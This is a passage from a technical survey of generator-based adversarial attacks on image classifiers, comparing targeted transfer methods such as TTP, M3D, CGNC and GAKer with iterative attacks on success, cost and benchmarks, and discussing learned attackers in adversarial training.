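| Surrogates | Average over four ordinary victims | ResNet-50 trained on stylised images |
|---|---:|---:|
| One, fixed | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| Two, trainable, no disagreement term | 80.4% | 31.5% |
| Two, trainable, with disagreement term | 93.6% | 65.4% |

The disagreement term accounts for most of the improvement. The first row also casts doubt on TTP's explanation for its success. A generator with one fixed surrogate, presumably trained with ordinary cross-entropy, came within about 2 points of TTP on the ordinary victims and beat GAP by 13. TTP's ablation supports that explanation, since its main loss alone had more than twice the success of GAP and CDA on a VGG-16 trained on stylised images. But M3D overtook TTP while training on class labels, so reliance on class boundaries can't be what limits targeted transfer.

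### From class labels to text

A generator can serve several targets if it receives the target $c$ as a second input. It then trains on random combinations of images and targets:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_c\big[\ell\big(f(x+g_\theta(x,c)),c\big)\big].$$

The multi-target adversarial network (MAN) covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes this way in 2019, but *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the large number of classes severely weakened its transfer. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, 2021) introduced C-GSP, a compromise that divides the classes into groups and trains one generator per group. With 50 classes per group, 20 generators cover ImageNet. Each target is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the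 class.

Fang and colleagues' generator, CGNC, receives a description of the target class, such as "a photo of a sea lion", instead of a one-hot vector, which contains no information about what the class looks like. CLIP's text encoder converts the description into 512 numbers. A small network condenses these to 16, which CGNC attaches to the image's features at several stages of the generator's encoder. Cross-attention layers in the decoder use the full 512 numbers to adjust the perturbation at each position.

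An attacker targeting only one class can fine-tune CGNC on that class's description for five more passes through the training data. Fine-tuning randomly masks patches of the perturbation so that the attack doesn't depend on one small region. The table gives success rates for eight target classes with a perturbation budget of 16, averaged over six unseen victim models.

| Attack | Generators for eight classes | Inception v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
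|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C-GSP | 1 | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| CGNC | 1 | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| TTP | 8 | 31.1% | 60.1% |
| CGNC, fine-tuned | 8 | 70.0% | 68.8% |

One CGNC generator did nearly as well as eight TTP generators with the ResNet-152 surrogate and much better with Inception v3.

Fang and colleagues credit CLIP's knowledge of the target classes, but their ablation suggests that it plays a small role. On four unseen victims, a version with one-hot vectors and no cross-attention averaged 57.4%. Switching to CLIP text raised this to 59.2%, and adding cross-attention raised it to 65.4%. They didn't try cross-attention with one-hot vectors, so its benefit may not depend on text. The one-hot version also beat C-GSP by about 10 points on the three victims that appear in both tests, which is more than half of CGNC's lead over C-GSP on those victims. Other changes, such as training on altered copies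 of each image, may explain those 10 points.

C-GSP and CGNC both get weaker as the number of classes grows, but CGNC weakens more slowly. With 200 classes and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, CGNC led C-GSP by 14.7 points. Fang and colleagues estimate that, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, five CGNC generators could cover ImageNet about as well as 20 C-GSP generators.

### Pictures as targets

C-GSP has no input for a class outside its list. A generator that takes a picture of the target could, in principle, handle any class the attacker can photograph. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, tested this with GAKer. A frozen copy of the surrogate, without its final classification layer, extracts features from the target picture, and GAKer adds them to the clean image's features throughout the generator. Training minimises

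$$d\big(F(x'),F(x_t)\big)+0.5\,d\big(F(x'-x),F(x_t)\big),$$

where $F$ extracts features, $x_t$ is the target picture and $d$ is 1 minus cosine similarity. The first term makes the adversarial image resemble the target to the surrogate, and the second does the same for the perturbation alone. Neither contains a class label.

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, GAKer's success rate for unseen classes was 41.7% on the surrogate itself. (The paper's text mistakenly gives this as the rate on VGG-19, which was 26.0%.) On seven unseen victim models, it averaged 12.8% for unseen classes, compared with 53.3% for the 200 training classes. The test also favoured GAKer, because Sun and colleagues preferred target images that the classifier recognised easily.

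Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, also use a target picture, but mainly to improve transfer to known classes. Their module resizes the picture and passes it through convolutions that produce a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$, then changes the generator's features $u$ to $(1+\alpha)u+\beta$. The loss pulls the adversarial image toward the target picture and away from the original, in both class scores and middle-layer features. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, AIM averaged 57.5% on nine unseen victim models, compared with 36.5% for TTP. However, Li and colleagues trained generators for only three classes (owl, goose and bulldog) and report no test on unseen classes.

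*Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) introduces CD-MTA, which, like LTP, trains on a middle layer of the surrogate. Its generator encodes the input image and the target picture with the same trainable encoder and keeps each feature's position when combining them. The main loss compares the adversarial image with the target picture in the surrogate's middle layer, where the feature map is a 14×14 grid. A smaller loss makes the generator's own encoder produce similar features for the adversarial image and the target picture.

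Gonçalves and colleagues used GAKer's split of 200 training classes and 800 unseen ones. The table gives average success rates for the unseen classes on eight unseen victim models. They appear to have copied two of GAKer's VGG-19 figures from the wrong columns, so the average here uses the original figures.

| Surrogate | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-19 | 0.7% | 6.8% | 19.1% |
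| ResNet-50 | 1.1% | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.0% | 13.8% | 28.5% |

CGNC accepts the name of an unseen class as input, but the images it generates are almost never classified as that class. In a separate check, about 30% of the misclassified images from CGNC and GAKer were assigned to one of the 200 training classes, even though every target was unseen. For CD-MTA and random noise, the share was about 20%, as expected if errors are no more likely to fall in a training class than in any other.

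"Unseen" classes here are those the generator wasn't trained on. The surrogate was trained on all 1,000 classes, so its features may contain information about the other 800. Gonçalves and colleagues make this criticism of GAKer, but it applies to CD-MTA's training too.

Their tests on other datasets remove this advantage. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CD-MTA averaged 9.4% on bird species, 15.0% on aircraft and 12.1% on car models, while GAKer stayed at about 1% or below. Results on the ten-class datasets are harder to interpret, because an attack that changes labels without regard to the target can succeed about 10% of the time. CD-MTA reached 16% to 19% on SVHN, but 9% to 13% on CIFAR-10 and 6% to 7% on STL-10.

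### The logit attack

Zhao, Liu and Larson challenged the case for targeted generators in *On Success and Simplicity* (2021). As *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) summarises their argument, researchers had made targeted transfer look harder than it is by stopping iterative attacks after a few steps. With enough steps, even simple attacks transfer well, and a simple loss makes them competitive with the best methods:

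$$L_{\text{logit}}=-Z_t(x'),$$

where $Z_t$ is the surrogate's raw score, or logit, for the target class.

*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) explains the logit loss's advantage over cross-entropy by comparing their gradients with respect to the target's score. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the target's probability rises, while the logit loss's gradient always has size 1. This explanation may be incomplete, because attacks that use only the gradient's sign take full-sized steps however small the gradient is. The two losses' gradients also differ in direction, since cross-entropy lowers rival classes' scores as well as raising the target's.

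The logit attack's success rate depends on the number of steps. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), it rose on one pair of models from 31.4% after 20 steps to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. On a harder pair, it rose from 3.4% after 20 steps to 11.6% after 300.

Sun and colleagues compared generators with iterative attacks, the strongest of which was SU. It ran for 300 steps with the logit loss plus a term that makes features from a random crop match those from the whole image. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), which introduced SU, found that this term improves little on the logit loss alone, so SU is a reasonable stand-in for the plain logit attack. The rates below are for classes in the generators' training sets. SU and GAKer cover 200 classes, but TTP covers only ten of these because it requires training a separate network for each class.

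| Surrogate | Unseen victims | SU, 300 steps | GAKer | TTP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | VGG, ResNet, DenseNet | 80.0% | 82.5% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception v3, ViT, DeiT, CLIP | 13.0% | 31.4% | 35.1% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet, DenseNet | 22.2% | 27.1% | 45.5% |
| VGG-19 | Inception v3, ViT, DeiT, CLIP | 4.2% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG, ResNet | 58.3% | 67.1% | 82.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception v3, ViT, DeiT, CLIP | 12.0% | 28.3% | 43.7% |

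The objection holds in the first row. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, SU reached 81% and TTP 79%, whereas DIM reached only 15% in Naseer and colleagues' original comparison. In the other rows, both generators did better than SU, often by a wide margin when the victim had a very different architecture. SU succeeded on at least 97% of images on every surrogate, so it fell behind because its perturbations transferred less well.

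Later papers don't always use such a strong baseline. Zhao, Chu and colleagues cite the logit attack, but they take the iterative results in their main comparison with M3D from the TTP paper. Fang and colleagues include both the logit attack and SU, but report only 16% for SU from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121. The different surrogate may explain some of the fivefold gap from Sun and colleagues' 81%, but the size of the gap suggests that the iterative attack's settings also matter.

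## Speed and success compared with iterative attacks

SU, the iterative attack in the last comparison, took 300 gradient steps per image, while a trained generator needs a single forward pass. The generator therefore uses much less computation per image, but it has to be trained first, which SU does not.

### The cost of one image

Suppose a forward pass through the victim model takes time $c$. A backward pass usually takes about $2c$, so an attack with $k$ gradient steps takes about $3kc$. A generator needs only one forward pass through its own network. If it is as large as the victim, it should be about 3 times as fast as FGSM, 30 times as fast as ten-step PGD and 900 times as fast as a 300-step attack.

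*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* reports times for making 1,000 adversarial images, excluding training time. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds, FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation-based attack took more than three hours.

Other measurements show smaller gains. The generator in *AT-GAN* (2019) made 1,000 adversarial digits in 0.2 seconds. Three other attacks took 0.3, 0.4 and 1.8 seconds, and a fourth, which runs several searches for each example, took at least two and a half minutes. A generator therefore saves little time over a fast gradient attack on a small classifier.

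Speed matters most when the attacker has a deadline. *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes attacks on the camera images that guide a drone. The learned attacker took 7.0 milliseconds per image, while ten steps of iterative optimisation took 307.5. Their average attack losses were similar, at 17.2 (standard deviation 4.5) for the learned attacker and 19.5 (standard deviation 7.2) for the iterative method. But the iterative method took longer than one cycle of the control loop, so the researchers could only run it offline.

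### When training pays for itself

Let $T_{\text{train}}$ be the generator's training time, and let $t_{\text{gen}}$ and $t_{\text{iter}}$ be the times that the generator and the iterative attack take per image. The generator saves time overall once the number of images exceeds

$$N=\frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{iter}}-t_{\text{gen}}}.$$

Suppose training takes 8 hours, the generator takes 0.005 seconds per image and an untargeted iterative attack takes 0.1 seconds per image. The generator then takes less total time, including training, only after $28{,}800/0.095$, or about 303,000 images.

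A generator may never save enough time over FGSM to make up for the time spent training it. On the times above, AdvGAN saves at most 0.06 seconds per 1,000 images, so it would need to generate at least a million images to make up for even one minute of training. Compared with the three-hour optimisation attack, it makes up for that minute after six images.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) report in *S4ST* that M3D, a targeted attack, takes about 10 hours on an RTX 4090 graphics card to train a generator for one target class. Their own iterative attack, S4ST, resizes and otherwise alters the image at each of 900 steps, and takes 1.45 seconds, apparently per image. At that rate, training the generator saves time only if it is used on more than about 25,000 images.

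M3D needs fewer images to make up for its training time when the iterative attack is slower. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* reports 2.3 and 2.6 seconds per image for two older iterative attacks. On comparable hardware, M3D would make up for its training time after about 16,000 and 14,000 images, respectively.

These numbers are for one target class. To cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, M3D would need about 10,000 hours of training, and it would save time over S4ST only if the attacker had more than 25 million images to attack, or 25,000 per class. On the usual test set of 1,000 images, each with its own target, S4ST would finish in 24 minutes.

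Training one generator for many classes reduces the total training time. C-GSP covers ImageNet with 20 generators. If each took 10 hours to train, C-GSP and S4ST would take the same total time at about 500,000 images, however the attacker divided them among the classes.

The time needed to train one generator per class also limits research. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) both compare iterative attacks with TTP on only ten target classes, using the generators released with TTP. Liu and colleagues also use ten classes. But anyone who downloads a trained generator skips the training, so the generator takes less time than an iterative attack from the first image.

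### A benchmark of transfer attacks

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The perturbation budget was 16 brightness levels. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless stated otherwise, and most untargeted iterative attacks took ten steps.

The table gives untargeted success rates on ResNet-50, followed by average rates over three other convolutional networks, four transformer-based networks and five defences. The last column is the published average over all 13 models, including ResNet-50.

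| Attack | ResNet-50 | Other convolutional | Transformers | Defences | Published average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Generators** | | | | | |
| LTP | 99.6% | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| CDA | 97.1% | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| dSVA | 68.0% | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1% | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| **Iterative attacks** | | | | | |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 27.7% |
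| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| BFA | 98.4% | 90.4% | 73.5% | 52.3% | 71.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| DRA | 94.3% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |

I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, and MI-FGSM adds momentum. BFA attacks the surrogate's internal features. MEF looks for perturbations whose neighbours also have a high loss. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it. OPS computes gradients on transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image.

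Including the surrogate model, ResNet-50, in the average inflates the results of attacks that transfer poorly. Without it, I-FGSM's average falls from 27.7% to 21.7%, while LTP's falls only from 75.1% to 73.0%.

Generators transferred far better than I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, the baselines in many generator papers. But MEF, DRA and OPS all had higher averages than LTP, the best generator. LTP did best on the three other convolutional networks, where it beat OPS by a fraction of a point.

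Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks from different categories can be misleading, because an attacker can combine them. DRA, for example, fine-tunes the surrogate model, and an attacker could train LTP's generator against that same model. DRA's 11-point lead over LTP therefore doesn't show that iterative search is better than a generator.

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues ran the iterative methods for 300 steps:

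| Attack | Type | ResNet-50 | Other convolutional | Transformers | Defences | Published average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| M3D | Generator | 88.5% | 76.0% | 51.3% | 17.2% | 46.8% |
| TTP | Generator | 71.1% | 52.3% | 24.7% | 12.3% | 29.9% |
| AIM | Generator | 69.4% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 6.3% | 23.2% |
| L2T | Iterative | 100.0% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 18.5% | 56.6% |
| Everywhere Attack | Iterative | 99.8% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 11.8% | 41.3% |
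| SU | Iterative | 100.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 10.8% |

L2T chooses a combination of image transformations at each step, and the Everywhere Attack pushes many regions of the image toward the target class at once. M3D beat every iterative attack in this table except L2T.

SU succeeded on 6.2% of images here when transferring from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. This is hard to reconcile with the 80% average that Sun and colleagues reported for transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG, ResNet and DenseNet victims. Both tests used 300 steps and the same budget. Different pretrained weights may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues note that the newer ResNet weights in a widely used software library were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend using these newer weights.

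### White-box strength and hybrids

Success rates often don't reveal the amortisation gap. LTP and I-FGSM both fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, because 16 brightness steps are enough for almost any competent untargeted attack. One of them could still have reached a much higher loss than the other.

In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, L2T succeeded 100% of the time, M3D 88.5% and TTP 71.1%. This suggests that the two generators, M3D and TTP, missed perturbations that existed within the budget. But both did slightly better on VGG-16, at 89.2% and 71.8%, than on ResNet-50, their supposed surrogate. If they were trained against an older version of ResNet-50, their results on the tested version aren't white-box.

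Iterative attacks also miss some perturbations that would fool a model, which is how AdvGAN beat PGD on a robust MNIST model. AdvGAN lowered the model's accuracy to 88.93%. With the same loss, PGD lowered it only to 93.79% and an optimisation-based attack to 91.69%, so AdvGAN's advantage didn't come from a better loss.

A hybrid attack would start from the generator's output and then take a few gradient steps. If it kept the best perturbation it found, its loss could never be lower than the generator's, but it wouldn't necessarily need fewer steps than an attack starting from the clean image. For example, suppose the classifier's score is $|x_1|-1$, the budget is 0.2, and the generator always subtracts 0.2 from $x_1$. For $x_1=1.1$, the generator has already found the best perturbation. For $x_1=-1.1$, it moves the image to $-1.3$, and gradient steps of 0.1 need four moves to reach the best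 point, $-0.9$. Starting from the clean image takes two steps in either case, so the hybrid takes just as many when averaged over the two images.

Published image attacks of this kind are hard to find. The closest is *GENADA* (2026), which attacks time series by applying a generator repeatedly. Each of its $T$ steps may use up to $1/T$ of the perturbation budget. Training begins with a few steps and gradually adds more, which saves memory and time. A tanh limits each change during training, but the finished attack uses the sign function instead, so every step uses its full share of the budget. Like NODE-AdvGAN, GENADA repeats a learned step instead of taking gradient steps through the victim model.

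A hybrid might also transfer less well than its generator, because the gradient steps would adapt the perturbation to the surrogate.

### Why a weaker white-box attack can transfer better

A generator can do worse than an iterative attack on the surrogate but better on the victim, as a simple example shows. Suppose the loss gradient for an image is $s+u$ on the surrogate and $s+v$ on the victim, where $s$ is common to both models and $u$ and $v$ are specific to each. Let $s$, $u$ and $v$ be mutually perpendicular, with lengths 1, 2 and 2, and let the perturbation have an $L_2$ norm of 1.

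An iterative attack follows the surrogate's whole gradient. A generator might learn only $s$, if $u$ varies from image to image in ways that are hard to predict. To a linear approximation, the losses rise by these amounts:

| Direction of the perturbation | Increase on surrogate | Increase on victim |
|---|---:|---:|
| $s+u$ (iterative attack) | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| $s$ (generator) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this model, the generator's amortisation gap helps its attacks transfer. A generator with enough capacity and training to learn $u$ as well would lose this advantage. The experimental evidence is mixed. Naseer and colleagues found that longer training made CDA weaker against adversarially trained victims but stronger against undefended ones.

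An iterative attack can also reduce $u$ by averaging gradients over altered copies of the image. If $u$ varied independently across 16 copies, averaging would shrink its length from 2 to 0.5, and the increase on the victim would rise from 0.45 to 0.89.

Liu and colleagues provide evidence that altering the image greatly improves the transfer of iterative attacks, so good transfer doesn't require a generator. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their baseline iterative attack averaged 0.8% targeted success over 14 victims. Adding S4ST's transformations raised this to 83.0%, while the time rose only from 1.24 to 1.45 seconds.

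### What success on defended models measures

The averages over five defences combine very different results. Wang and colleagues used an adversarially trained model (AT); a denoiser (HGD); randomised smoothing (RS), which adds random noise and takes a vote; and two methods that try to remove the perturbation before classification (NRP and DiffPure). The table gives untargeted success rates against the first three.

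| Attack | AT | HGD | RS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 40.0% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% |
| CDA | 42.1% | 94.8% | 31.3% |
| LTP | 41.1% | 97.3% | 29.4% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% |

LTP clearly defeats the denoiser. Its 41.1% success rate against the adversarially trained model probably consists mostly of mistakes the model would make without an attack. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success and doesn't report this model's error rate on clean inputs, but several attacks whose scores differ greatly elsewhere all score close to 40% on it, and the lowest score in the untargeted tables is 38.4%.

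If the model's error rate on clean images were 38%, LTP's score would mean that the attack fooled the model on only about 5% of the images it had classified correctly, ignoring any errors the attack happened to correct. The results for randomised smoothing are lower but follow the same pattern.

Targeted attacks largely avoid this problem, because an ordinary misclassification rarely produces the attacker's chosen class. M3D, TTP and L2T each succeeded on only 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained model. OPS reached 45.2%, which is odd because its targeted success rate on the undefended VGG-16 was only 19.7%.

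DRA and OPS have much higher untargeted success rates at the same budget, which shows that transferred perturbations can fool this model. DRA's success also suggests that LTP's surrogate may limit it more than its generator. Training LTP against DRA's fine-tuned surrogate would test this.

A targeted attack can change a defended model's labels fairly often while almost never producing the target label. Liu and colleagues tested S4ST against a model trained to resist changes of one brightness step. S4ST's targeted perturbations changed the labels of 31.0% of the images that the model had first labelled correctly, but only 2.2% of the attacked images received the target label. The corresponding figures for the baseline iterative attack were 19.1% and 0.0%.

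### What counts as an equal comparison

Liu and colleagues also compared generators directly with newer iterative attacks, using ten target classes, ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The table shows their average targeted success rates over five convolutional networks, five vision transformers and five models trained for robustness. The last column gives the average $L_2$ norm of the perturbations.

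| Attack | Type | Convolutional | Transformers | Robust models | $L_2$ norm |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C-GSP | Generator | 44.0% | 20.1% | 28.7% | 15.4 |
| TTP | Generator | 53.6% | 26.0% | 37.8% | 19.9 |
| M3D | Generator | 80.7% | 58.7% | 52.0% | 19.2 |
| SU | Iterative | 37.9% | 13.3% | 29.2% | 23.5 |
| CFM | Iterative | 87.6% | 63.2% | 63.8% | 23.6 |
| S4ST | Iterative | 93.3% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 23.6 |

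Generators beat SU on most victim models, as they did in Sun and colleagues' comparison, but CFM and S4ST outperform all three generators. CFM mixes features from clean images into those of the adversarial image at each step.

The two kinds of attack start with different information. M3D and TTP trained on 50,000 images from the dataset used to train the victims, and C-GSP trained on 1.2 million. S4ST needs only the surrogate and the image it attacks. Liu and colleagues call the use of the victims' training data a leak that violates a strict black-box setting. They also list all three generators, along with SU and CFM, as having used victim models to tune their settings.

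TTP worked almost as well with paintings in place of its ordinary ImageNet images, so the leak may matter less than it seems. But TTP still used photographs of the target class, and the surrogate learned from ImageNet, which helps S4ST too. Some iterative methods also depend on large extra datasets. DRA, for example, fine-tunes its surrogate on 1.2 million images.

Attacks with the same $L_\infty$ budget can produce perturbations of different sizes. M3D's perturbations were about 18% smaller than S4ST's in $L_2$ norm, and C-GSP's were smaller still. Some of S4ST's lead may therefore come from using more of the permitted change.

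The size of the budget can also change the ranking. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* tests AaF, which fine-tunes a finished adversarial image and averages the versions produced along the way. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit attack with AaF matched TTP at a budget of 16, succeeding on 78.8% of images. At a budget of 8, it succeeded on 44.8%, compared with 38.6% for TTP. The downloaded generators may have suited the larger budget, which Naseer and colleagues used in their own experiments. A generator retrained for a budget of 8 might have done better.

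In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues argue that transfer attacks should be compared at equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps. When they gave iterative attacks 30 minutes per batch, an older attack that combines momentum with random resizing did better than some more elaborate ones. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting how much computation each attack uses, because many newer attacks calculate several gradients at each step.

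An equal-time comparison between a generator and an iterative attack depends on whether the generator's training time counts. If it does, M3D's 10 hours of training, spread over 1,000 images, would give an iterative attack 36 seconds per image, about 25 times what S4ST uses. Liu and colleagues tested one way to use some of that time, averaging gradients over ten altered copies of the image at every step. On the separate test with a different target for each image, this raised S4ST's success rate from 92.3% to 95.8% on convolutional networks and from 73.8% to 83.7% on transformers. If training time doesn't count, the iterative attack gets only the time of one forward pass through the generator, too little for even one gradient step through a surrogate of the same size.

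## Learned attackers inside adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. It needs new examples for every batch because the classifier's weights keep changing. A fast attack generator could supply them, and Baluja and Fischer suggested training a classifier against a changing set of ATNs. However, the classifier can learn to defeat the generator without becoming robust.

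### The min-max problem

Let $w$ be the classifier's weights. Adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_w(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation for each image, and the outer minimisation changes the classifier to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure by showing that, under suitable conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to $w$ equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. If the attack finds a weaker perturbation, the update can point in the wrong direction. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) warn that training may then cycle without converging.

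The inner problem is slow to solve because PGD needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier at every step. With ten steps, plus the pass that updates the weights, training should take about 11 times as long as usual. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, Jiang and colleagues measured 1,355 seconds per pass through the training data with PGD, compared with 107 for ordinary training.

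Replacing the separate search with a generator $g_\theta$ gives

$$\min_w\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_w(x+g_\theta(x)),y)\big].$$

A training step works as it does for any attack generator, except that the classifier is no longer frozen. The step updates the generator's weights to raise the loss and the classifier's weights to lower it.

This generator has to keep training as long as the classifier does. It saves time because it retains what it learned from earlier batches, while PGD starts over on every image.

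### Beating the generator without becoming robust

Write $M(w)$ for the true worst-case loss and $J(w,\theta)$ for the loss that the generator reaches. The generator's loss can't exceed the true maximum, and it falls short by the amortisation gap $G(w,\theta)$:

$$J(w,\theta)=M(w)-G(w,\theta).$$

The classifier trains to lower $J$. It can do this by lowering $M$, which makes it more robust, or by widening $G$, which only makes the generator worse. A low training loss doesn't show which has happened.

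The classifier with score $|x_1|-1$ shows how training can favour the wrong model. As before, two images with label $+1$ have $x_1=1.1$ and $x_1=-1.1$, the budget is 0.2, and the loss is minus the score. Suppose both images also have a second pixel, $x_2=1.25$, so a classifier could use the score $x_2-1$ instead. The generator can only add the same perturbation to both images.

| Classifier's score | Loss against the generator | True worst-case loss | Robust accuracy |
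|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $\lvert x_1\rvert-1$ | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| $x_2-1$ | −0.05 | −0.05 | 100% |

Training against this generator favours the first classifier because that classifier has the lower loss. But a separate search fools the first classifier on both images and doesn't fool the second on either.

A fixed attack rule such as FGSM has the same weakness, since the loss it reaches can't exceed the true maximum either. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM examples. It labelled 79.9% of test images correctly under FGSM but only 0.1% under 20-step PGD. Such a classifier masks its gradients, so one long step along the gradient at the clean image does little harm even though damaging perturbations exist nearby.

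This failure can appear suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, trained a classifier with FGSM from random starting points. After about 70 of 110 passes through the data, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell rapidly to zero. The finished classifier still labelled 83.8% of clean images correctly, so accuracy on clean images did not reveal the failure.

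Learned attacks can sometimes reveal weaknesses in a classifier that masks its gradients. *Machine vs Machine* (2017), an early min-max defence, trained an attack network against classifiers already hardened against gradient-based attacks. FGSM had little effect on these classifiers, but the attack network raised their error rates to about 90% or more at perturbation budgets of 0.2 and above, possibly because it learns from gradients at many perturbed images, while FGSM uses only the gradient at one clean image. However, this network trained against a fixed classifier, whereas in joint training the classifier changes as soon as the attack network finds a weakness.

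### Attackers that read the classifier's gradient

A generator that receives only the image has information about the classifier only from its own past training. One remedy is to give it the classifier's current gradient as well. Lee and colleagues did this in the Generative Adversarial Trainer (2017), which *Robustness-via-Synthesis* lists among the early defences to replace FGSM's sign step. Their generator turns an image's loss gradient into a perturbation, and the classifier trains on both the original and the perturbed image.

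Jiang and colleagues tested how much the gradient matters by training CIFAR-10 classifiers against three attackers. The first receives only the image, and the second also receives the gradient of the loss at that image. The third applies the second network twice, with a new gradient the second time, to imitate two steps of PGD. All three use a tanh to limit the perturbation to 0.031, or about 8 brightness steps.

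| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under 100-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.0% | – | 1,311 |
| Network, image only | 94.5% | 0.01% | – | 294 |
| Network, image and gradient | 85.8% | 51.2% | 47.7% | 618 |
| The same network, applied twice | 85.4% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 805 |

Training against the image-only attacker gave almost no protection. The classifier kept the high clean accuracy typical of ordinary training, which suggests that it learned to resist the generator easily. An attacker that also receives the classifier's gradient produces useful training examples in less than half the time PGD takes. In Amos's terms, it is only semi-amortised, because every perturbation requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier.

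At the end of training, the learned attackers were almost as strong as a long PGD search. The two-step attacker reduced the accuracy of the classifier trained with it to 52.7%, while 100 steps of PGD reduced it to 52.1%. The one-step attacker reduced its classifier's accuracy to 49.7%, compared with 47.7% for PGD.

It is less clear that learned attackers train better classifiers than PGD does. Jiang and colleagues took their PGD baseline for CIFAR-10 from Mądry and colleagues instead of training their own. Dong, Deng and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results, so they retrained the method with the settings they used for their own models. The resulting classifier reached 47.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 49.4% for a classifier trained with PGD. Their version may have missed an important detail, but the original advantage may also have come from a weak baseline.

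### Training on varied attacks

If a generator outputs one perturbation per image, the classifier only has to learn to resist one pattern at a time. Jang and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this with a recursive, stochastic generator, which refines its perturbation over several rounds and uses a random input to produce different perturbations for the same image.

Adversarial Distributional Training (ADT), the method of Dong, Deng and colleagues, makes variety part of the objective. For each image, the attacker chooses a probability distribution $p$ over perturbations within the budget:

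$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(f_w(x+\delta),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)\Big].$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is. Without this term, the attacker's best distribution would put all its probability on the single perturbation with the highest loss, because the average loss over a distribution can't exceed that maximum. ADT would then reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

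Suppose the attacker could choose between only two perturbations, with losses of 2.0 and 1.9. With $\lambda=0$, it would always choose the first. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best probabilities are proportional to $e^{2.0/0.1}$ and $e^{1.9/0.1}$. The attacker would then choose the first 73% of the time and the second 27%, so the classifier would have to learn to resist both.

The simplest version of ADT searches for a separate distribution for every image. It draws a perturbation by computing

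$$\delta=\epsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r),$$

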